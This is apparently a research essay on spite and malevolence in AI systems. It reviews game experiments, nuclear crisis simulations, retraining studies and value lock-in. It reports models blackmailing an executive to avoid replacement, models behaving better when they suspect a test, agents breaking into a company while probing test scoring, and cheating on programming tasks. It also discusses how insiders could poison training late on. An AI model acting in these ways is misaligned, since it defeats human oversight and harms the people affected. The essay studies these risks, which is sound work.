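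In the study's version of the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A player who refuses an offer of 20 points gives up 20 points and deprives the proposer of 80. In a single game, a player whose only motive for refusing was spite would do so if s was above 0.25. People often refuse low offers, and models' training data includes accounts of experiments in which they do, so a model's refusal could come from spite, a sense of fairness or imitation.

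Bin Tareaf therefore changed the payoffs so that a player who refused received 40 points. A self-interested player should now refuse anything below 40 and accept anything above it. All the models faced the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each. Only one model, the only one with special training in reasoning, switched from refusing to accepting at 40 points. Two models' cut-offs moved partway towards 40, two moved in the wrong direction, and three models never developed a clear cut-off.

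For models like these last three, a refused offer is almost no evidence of motive, because they may not have connected the offer with what they stood to gain or lose. Larger models probably do better, but a study of spite has to show this before treating a refusal that leaves the model worse off as a sign of ill will.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In a 2024 military simulation, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues gave earlier models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Llama 2, control of invented countries, and several of the models tended to escalate. Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Kenneth Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario.

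In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer and more elaborate simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

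The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. The simulation gave each action a number, but the models saw only descriptions. Returning all forces to their original positions was 0, a tactical nuclear strike was 450, a threat to destroy major cities was 850, and full nuclear war was 1,000. Eight actions below zero involved some kind of concession.

By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached strategic nuclear threats. Three games ended in full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

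The models' use of nuclear weapons may not show that they like using them, since much in the simulation pushed them toward it. Press coverage nonetheless presented it as a preference, as in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

### What caused the escalation?

The scoring rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne says territory stands for any contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players want only to win such a contest, no division can make both better off, and the usual reason for expecting a settlement, that fighting wastes something both sides value, mostly disappears. Mutual destruction was the main outcome both had reason to avoid.

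This also makes the unused concessions less surprising. A model that withdrew its forces lost ground to an opponent that did not, and the rules gave it nothing in return. It could propose a ceasefire, but no available agreement would have rewarded both sides and ended the game. A model that cared about the lives at stake might still have conceded, but none did. That may reflect the models' priorities, or only that they treated the exercise as a game to win.

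The scenarios added to the pressure. In one, the player was told that backing down would make allies defect; in another, that whichever side struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation; and in a third, that nuclear weapons were taboo but that, with the nation's survival in danger, "all options must be considered". Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war in the first-strike scenario, the only time any model did so.

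The other two full nuclear wars were accidents that the simulation introduced. At nuclear levels, each action had a 5% to 15% chance of jumping one to three steps up the ladder. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post criticising the study, points out that accidents could only escalate the conflict, and counts 46 of them in the 21 games. In the two accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen something short of full nuclear war. Payne reports this clearly, but also writes in one place that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the top level, which the post is right to criticise. Accidents don't explain the frequent use of tactical weapons, though, which the models mostly chose themselves.

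Dispositions still mattered. In the scenario about losing allies, the same rules led to very different games:

| Players | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 850 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 575 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | 125 | 40 |

The two copies of GPT-5.2 never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, even though one side slowly lost territory throughout. The scoring can't explain that restraint. Across the tournament, Claude often escalated further than it had said it would once the stakes were high, but it never chose full nuclear war.

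GPT-5.2 showed more restraint in games without a deadline. In those games, the median of its highest action in each game was 175, and it lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, and it won three-quarters of them. Payne suggests that safety training gave it a high threshold for escalation, not an absolute limit. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including ones about a first strike and regime survival, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

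Gemini appeared to cultivate a reputation for madness, but it may have been following its instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. The comparison between models supports him, since Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of turns and GPT-5.2 never did.

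Another possible source of escalation is the text that models learn from. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes that published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Private doubts seldom reach the training data. On this account, models escalate because they have learned how strategists write, even if they do not value conflict. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing models trained on different collections of text.

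Panda and Reddie also argue that such games are evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would behave. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, similarly finds that these abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation. Both criticisms are fair, but they matter less for understanding the models themselves.

For that purpose, the most useful change would be to the rules. An experimenter could keep the models and scenarios the same and add a ceasefire that leaves both sides with more than they could expect from fighting. If the models accepted it, the original scoring probably caused most of the escalation. If some models kept refusing, that would be much better evidence of conflict-seeking behaviour. In the reasons Payne quotes, the models cite territory, reputation and survival, and never describe the other side's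 suffering as a benefit.

### Threats in pursuit of harmless goals

A model can also make threats when nobody has told it to compete. In its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional company. In the main blackmail test, the model's assigned goal was to promote American competitiveness. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair.

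In a simulation described in "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), AI models managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80. Nobody had suggested blackmail, although the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent their replacement.

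When the executive shared the model's goal and had no plan to replace it, no model blackmailed him, so the scandal alone didn't lead to blackmail. Some models blackmailed him when they faced only a conflict over goals, and some did when they faced only replacement. These control conditions suggest that the models used blackmail to protect either their goal or their own position.

The model's threat also gave the executive a way out, because it said it would keep his secret if he cancelled the replacement. A spiteful system might have exposed him anyway, or kept trying to ruin him after he gave in. The experiment didn't continue long enough to show whether this model would. Extensions could test whether it releases the information after the executive cancels the replacement, or after the replacement has gone ahead and exposing him would achieve nothing.

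Claude Opus 4's behaviour also varied with whether it thought the situation was real. In a version where it was told to consider this, it used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real and about 7% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The model may behave better when it suspects that someone is watching, or the runs may have differed in some other way that affected both its belief and its behaviour.

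In the 2026 follow-up by Lynch and colleagues, some models never tampered with company records, but each was tested only 20 times. A model that never does something in 20 independent runs could still do it up to 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean result in such a small test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe across millions of uses.

### Serious harm without hostility

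An adversary can also tamper with an AI system so that it works against the people who run it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) summarises research on this kind of "betrayal". One method is the data poisoning described earlier. The researchers think that attackers may have a significant advantage, and that fear of betrayal may deter reckless AI development.

This argument is about security and deterrence, and it doesn't measure whether ordinary models are disloyal. But it shows another way that outward behaviour can mislead. A system that sabotages its owner's power grid may have no hostility towards its owner, since the motive could belong entirely to whoever tampered with the system.

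In a real attack in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As far as investigators could tell, no hostile person was behind it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. If so, the company was an obstacle to that goal, and the agents could have attacked it without aiming to harm it.

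### How could a test tell spite from strategy?

Suppose two models divide points over several rounds, and after each round one of them can give up 1 point to take 3 from the other. The experimenter varies whether taking the points brings a benefit, whether anyone sees who took them, and whether the game continues. To separate vengeful spite from general spite, the experimenter also varies whether the partner has cheated or played fairly.

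| Situation | Self-interested model | Vengeful model | Generally spiteful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cheated, can see the punishment and will play again | May punish | Punishes | Punishes |
| Partner cheated, nobody can see and the game is over | Doesn't punish | Punishes | Punishes |
| Partner was fair, nobody can see and the game is over | Doesn't punish | Doesn't punish | Punishes |
| As above, but there is a large bonus for finishing ahead | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |

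We can't distinguish between the three in the first and last situations. Most of the games described above resemble one of these two, because their players either meet again or compete to win. The second and third situations remove the practical reasons for doing harm.

The experimenter can also measure how strong the spite is by changing how many points the partner loses for each point the model gives up. A model with spite s will give up 1 point to take h points from its partner if s times h is greater than 1. If it does so to take 3 points but not to take 2, its s is between one-third and one-half. As with the offers in the ultimatum game, testing several amounts shows more than a single choice. A model that takes points at random, or regardless of the amounts, probably hasn't understood the game.

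Some models may use any option they are given. A matching option to give up 1 point so that the partner gains 3 would reveal this, because a spiteful model shouldn't choose it. Giving both options neutral names and varying their order would help show whether a model is responding to the consequences or to the wording.

A fair test also needs many runs. If a model takes points from fair partners 10% of the time, and the background rate of careless choices is 5%, the experimenter needs about 430 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running that many is easy with language models, but Payne's study had only 21 games.

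The hardest condition to create is one where the model believes nobody is watching. Telling a model that its choice is private may make it suspect a test, as the results for Claude Opus 4 suggest. A more convincing design would let the model infer this, for instance from records showing that the system deletes each round's history and that the other player has left. Researchers could also check whether internal features associated with cruelty become active when the model punishes, although these features are hard to interpret.

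Even a model that punishes under all these conditions may be following a habit it learned in longer games. To check, the experimenter could remind it that the game is over and ask it to work out, before it chooses, what punishment would achieve. A model that was only applying a rule for deterrence then has a reason to stop. If it correctly answers that punishment would achieve nothing except the other player's loss, and still gives up some of its own payoff to punish, habit is a much less likely explanation.

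## Would such dispositions last in an advanced system?

How much an early influence matters depends on what later training does to it, and on what the system does about it once it can think about its own goals. Suppose the data-centre company finds out what its vindictive executive did, dismisses him and retrains the negotiating system on fair deals. If the retraining removes the grudges, his influence ends after a few months. If the system keeps them, or passes them on to later systems that it helps to build, his emails could still be harming negotiations long after he has left. Hostility that came from a badly scored training game could likewise be removed or persist.

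Macé and colleagues concentrate on spite because they expect preferences to last longer than an agent's other dispositions. An agent may change its methods as it learns, but it generally has reason to protect its preferences, because a future version with different preferences would pursue different goals. If preferences do last, a small reduction in spite during training could have very long-lasting effects, even in an AI that ended up misaligned. But it is hard to shape the preferences of a system that won't turn out as its developers intended, and Macé and colleagues consider two accounts of how those preferences might form.

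### Two accounts of how goals form

The accounts differ over path dependence, the degree to which a system's final goals depend on the order and early stages of its training. When path dependence is high, events follow this sequence:

1. Early training gives the system a loose set of motives that tend to earn a high score, such as hurting partners who cheat.
2. At some point these motives harden into a fairly coherent goal.
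3. By then the system understands its training well enough to see that scoring highly is the best way to reach the outside world with its goal intact. It behaves as its developers want, so further training finds little to correct.

On this account, the timing of malicious influence matters more than the amount. A malevolent insider with a few weeks' access at the right stage could achieve more than one who controlled the final months. But the insider would have to predict which motives the data would produce and what fixed goal those motives would turn into. Macé and colleagues say that anyone trying to prevent spite faces the same two problems. Some critics think the second prediction is hopeless, and Macé and colleagues consider that debate too undeveloped to settle. If the critics are right, a saboteur can't control the outcome any better than a careful developer can. A spiteful system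 could still arise by accident, for example if a company happened to use many zero-sum games early in training.

When path dependence is low, the final goal depends only on the training objective and the network's built-in tendencies (the kinds of solution that training reaches most easily). The executive's emails would then not affect the final goal unless they were still part of the training at the end. To have a lasting effect, a malevolent person would need control over the objective itself. Accidental hostility would be more regular, because every company that ranked its agents against each other would tend to get the same result. It would also be easier to fix, by changing the scoring. Macé and colleagues add that such a fix would work only if the network's built-in tendencies do not favour systems that merely pretend to share the developers' goal, and if the system carries the intended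 goal into unfamiliar situations.

Much of what acts like a built-in tendency in a language model comes from pretraining text, and developers share most of that text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied the internal features behind emergent misalignment in four open models. Turning up a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they traced the features back to a million web documents, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. A company could therefore remove all of a malevolent employee's influence and still have a model that can act like a villain.

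### How much does retraining undo?

Emergent misalignment, at least, is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues started with a copy of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with programming.

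The two treatments had different effects. The copy retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, which suggests that advice from another field suppressed the general nastiness without fully reversing what the model had learned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues caution that their result covers only this type of misalignment. In addition, only a few thousand training examples separated the misaligned model from a well-behaved one, so there was little to undo.

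A low misalignment score after retraining can also be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions resembled the original harmful training, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. That is still very low, but it would mean about 4,000 misaligned answers in a million such conversations.

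Mixing good and bad examples from the start left much more misalignment in the model. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary good conversations, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22% when the questions resembled the harmful examples. This matters because bad data that enters real training, by accident or through sabotage, will normally be mixed with good data.

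Other studies have found hidden dispositions that survive safety training, as happened with the model that learned to cheat on Anthropic's programming tasks. The surviving disposition is usually a response to particular circumstances, and developers who know those circumstances can train against it directly. A malevolent insider could choose circumstances that nobody is likely to test, whereas accidental hostility will sometimes appear in circumstances that developers already test.

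### Does pretraining text leave a mark?

If a few hundred examples can reverse fine-tuning, influences that enter earlier and in larger amounts might last longer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Some models were also trained on synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and others on documents in which AI systems behaved well. These documents made up about 1% of the text when added throughout training. In other versions, the researchers added about a tenth as many in a short extra stage at the end.

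All the models then went through the same post-training, which included 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. The researchers measured how often each model, addressed as an AI, chose the misaligned of two actions:

| Added documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| AIs behaving badly, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
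| AIs behaving badly, at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| AIs behaving well, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| AIs behaving well, at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

The good documents had a lasting effect, but the bad ones did so only when they came late, and even then the gap from the ordinary model shrank from 29 percentage points to about 6. Models trained all along on documents about badly behaved AIs ended up better behaved than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training, but they have no firm explanation.

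Good influences are not necessarily more durable than bad ones. Post-training generally reinforces the influence of good documents and counteracts that of bad ones, which gives the good ones an advantage, but a malevolent company could do the opposite. In a later test, fine-tuning on harmful examples still produced emergent misalignment in models that had been given a good start.

The study included a personality test that comes closer to spite. One question is whether it would be all right to destroy someone's business as payback for damage to one's own, and two of the four answers recommend sabotage or false rumours. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on this test. So the only measurement here that concerns revenge gives little sign that early text has a lasting effect, although the results for psychopathy were inconclusive.

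These are small models, and choosing between two written actions is far simpler than running a negotiation. The researchers also had the resources for only one training run per mixture. Tice and colleagues cite Ji and others (2025), who found that language models resist further training and tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, more so as models and datasets grow. If that holds for the largest models, the effects could be more persistent than the table suggests.

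### Evidence from larger models

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Its motive can be either to obey a charter that shares out work fairly or to pick the cheapest crew. They trained their largest model, which had 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of text about AI dispatchers that follow the charter. They then taught it the job with 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

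The model followed the charter 90% of the time when the researchers tested it on cases where the motives disagreed. They then repeated the last stage of training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed so that the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. After this, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. A model trained on text about profit-seeking dispatchers was also vulnerable. Its preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46% after the same number of examples favouring the charter.

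If a grudge behaves like the charter, the company could undo the effect of a very large amount of vindictive text with a few hundred examples, if it chose them well. The 8,192 original examples left the charter motive in place because a profit-seeking dispatcher would have made the same choices. Similarly, thousands of examples of routine deals might leave a system's vindictiveness in place, because a vindictive system would have signed those deals too. The company would need examples in which the system accepts a fair offer from a supplier who has insulted or cheated it.

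The result also means that a malevolent employee with access to the last stage of training could undo years of careful work with a small file. In these experiments, whoever controls the end of training has the most influence, which is the opposite of what the high path-dependence account predicts.

Interviewing the model that had abandoned the charter wouldn't have revealed the change, because it knew the charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as the model that still followed them. When Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning on another model that could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. They are unsure whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Most of their results come from a single run, and they acknowledge that AI companies may have better methods.

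The companies' own findings differ. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when a model learns to reason, with no clear benefit in more realistic tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that documents about the principles Anthropic sets for its models improved behaviour in situations unlike the training, and that such effects can survive reinforcement learning. Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, reports that training on situations very like its blackmail test made blackmail much rarer but didn't improve a broader assessment. So a developer can remove one symptom of a disposition without changing the rest of it.

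These experiments make it unlikely that early motives in today's models become too fixed to correct. They are much weaker evidence about advanced systems. On the high path-dependence account, correction fails once a system has a coherent goal and understands that training threatens it, and nothing indicates that the models in these experiments were protecting a goal. Tice and colleagues suggest that starting post-training with better values might stop a model from forming and protecting a bad goal early, but they haven't tested this.

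### Would a wiser system give up its spite?

A system that can examine its own goals might change them without any help from its developers. There are arguments in both directions.

One argument that such dispositions would last is that an agent judges any change to its preferences by the preferences it already has. If a vengeful system considers whether to become forgiving, it will judge the forgiving version to be worse because that version would let cheats escape. Greater intelligence wouldn't alter this, but it would make the system better at noticing and preventing attempts to change it.

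But a system's own preferences can give it a reason to change them. In the small market described earlier, a spiteful system counted each dollar its rival earned as a loss of a third of a dollar. When both systems were spiteful, each earned 13.5, which is worth 9 by that standard. If both gave up their spite, each would earn 16, which is worth 10.7 by the same spiteful standard. Two such systems should therefore prefer to give up their spite together, if each could check that the other had done so. Neither would do it alone, because if its rival stayed spiteful, the outcome would be worth only 7.2 by the old standard.

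This offers a way out of mild spite without moral improvement. It stops working once each system values its rival's loss as much as its own gain, and it does nothing for victims who have nothing to trade. In the discussion of *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus similarly says that altruists could probably bargain with people who are merely selfish, but would find it much harder with people who positively value suffering.

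The opposing argument is that much spite comes from mistaken beliefs. A negotiator may hate a rival because he wrongly believes that the rival cheated him, or that every gain for the rival comes at his expense. A wiser agent would discover the truth and no longer have a reason for the hatred. An agent might also notice that its wish to punish came from a need for deterrence that no longer exists. Althaus observes that some people with strong malevolent traits don't endorse their malevolent urges and would remove them if they could.

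Some people endorse their own malevolent dispositions and regard empathy as weakness. Reflection might remove whatever hesitation they still have. Fanatical beliefs that forbid doubt may be just as resistant to reflection. Althaus quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked. A lifetime of careful reasoning evidently did not lead him to abandon this view. But he accepted the premises of his religious tradition, so his example doesn't show what someone would conclude after questioning those premises too.

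Each argument can be right about some agents, because learning more corrects beliefs but needn't change basic desires. Spite that depends on a false belief should disappear once the agent corrects that belief, but spite that the agent values for its own sake, and approves of having, could survive any amount of learning. Experimenters could begin to tell these apart by convincing a vengeful model that the supposed offence never happened. If it still tried to punish the other party, correcting more of its beliefs would probably not remove its spite.

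If developers ask an AI to serve what its principal would want after long reflection, that might soften the influence of an executive who is ashamed of his temper, but probably not of one who is proud of it.

It is harder to predict whether accidental spite would last, because it doesn't come from a person who could endorse or reject it. A system might have a habit of punishing rivals alongside a general wish to be helpful, and notice that they conflict. It could drop the habit as a flaw in its training, or narrow its idea of whom it ought to help. Nobody knows which would be more common.

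Greater intelligence could also bring back hostility that developers had removed. A commenter on *Claude is now alignment pretrained* doubts that removing examples of bad behaviour from pretraining would have a lasting effect, since a clever enough AI could work out its own reasons to behave badly. This is convincing for threats and deception, which are useful for many goals. It is less convincing for spite, since an agent that doesn't value a rival's suffering for its own sake can't find a reason to do so just by learning more facts. Training against spite might therefore last longer than training against threats.

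### Who would make their values permanent?

Buhler argues that malevolent values, if they ever gained control, would stay in control longer than other values. His concern is lock-in, the entrenching of a set of values so firmly that nobody can later change them. He thinks altruistic people would mostly want to keep their options open and build AI systems that humans can correct. Careless people would have no particular reason to make their systems' goals permanent, but malevolent people seem dangerously likely to try.

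He draws on Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), who discuss how advanced AI could keep values stable for very long periods and give examples of past rulers who seem to have wanted such stability. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and gave his monuments names meaning that they would stand forever. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. An AI that kept enforcing his wishes might have prevented this.

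The argument has three premises: malevolent people want permanence more than others do, goals that nobody tries to make permanent tend to drift, and the technology for making goals permanent would work. The first is plausible for narcissists who care about their legacy, but less so for impulsive psychopaths or for schemers who want power in their own lifetimes. The examples also don't show that malevolence causes the desire for permanence. Akhenaten may simply have been devout, and people who aren't malevolent write constitutions to make their values last. Even decent people might rush to entrench their values if they feared someone worse would do so first.

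The second premise looks weakest. Buhler gives the example of a developer who carelessly builds an AI that only wants to make paperclips. He thinks she is unlikely to have made sure it would keep that goal forever. But a capable AI would have its own reason to protect the goal, the same reason Macé and colleagues expect preferences to last. If advanced systems protect their goals, accidental goals could become permanent without any human wanting it. Otherwise, malevolent people would need another way to make their values last.

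The most obvious way to make such dispositions last is to keep control of the training. Baines and colleagues' results suggest that if a ruler gave an AI his values today, anyone who retrained it on a few hundred examples could remove them. To prevent this, he would have to stop others from retraining or replacing the system, which takes political power and good security more than a special kind of AI. Malevolent people may have an advantage here because they are more willing to exclude everyone else. Rules that divide control over training among several people or institutions would work against lock-in whether or not AI systems protect their goals.

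### Is a flawed copy of cruel values still dangerous?

Buhler claims that a flawed copy of cruel values could still be very bad. He bases this on the idea, for which he cites DiGiovanni, that bad outcomes are less complex and fragile than good ones. A great deal of suffering is enough to make a future terrible, while a good future may need many things at once, such as freedom, friendship, variety and the absence of pain, and losing any one could spoil it.

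A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why this might matter. Suppose a good set of values has ten essential parts, and training has a 90% chance of copying each part correctly, independently of the others. All ten would survive only about 35% of the time, whereas a sadist's values would survive 90% of the time if they had just one essential part.

Vengeance has more parts than this, but losing some of them makes it worse. Suppose the executive wants to hurt people who cross him, but only the guilty, only in proportion, and only until they apologise. If training copies the wish and each of the three limits independently, with a 90% chance for each, there is a 24% chance that the wish survives and at least one limit is lost, and a 10% chance that the wish disappears. On these assumptions, training is more than twice as likely to make the vengeance worse as to remove it.

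The conclusion depends on how simple cruelty is. To make people suffer deliberately, a system has to recognise who can suffer, know what hurts them and value their suffering. A system that misjudged who can suffer might direct its cruelty at cartoon characters. Good values may also be more robust than the argument assumes, since people could be happy in many kinds of future. And mistakes are unlikely to be independent. A system that badly misunderstands human minds would probably be poor at both pleasing and tormenting people.

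In language models, errors may also tend toward villainy. Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that models can draw on many stories about villains, so a poor copy of the executive might be closer to a stock villain than to something harmlessly incoherent. But such a character would be easy to notice, and a company that noticed it early could retrain the model before it did much damage.

The danger extends to values that came from well-meaning people. For example, a conscientious judge may believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, but only after a fair trial and within strict limits. If an AI learned her wish to punish but lost the limits, her good intentions would not reduce the harm to its victims.
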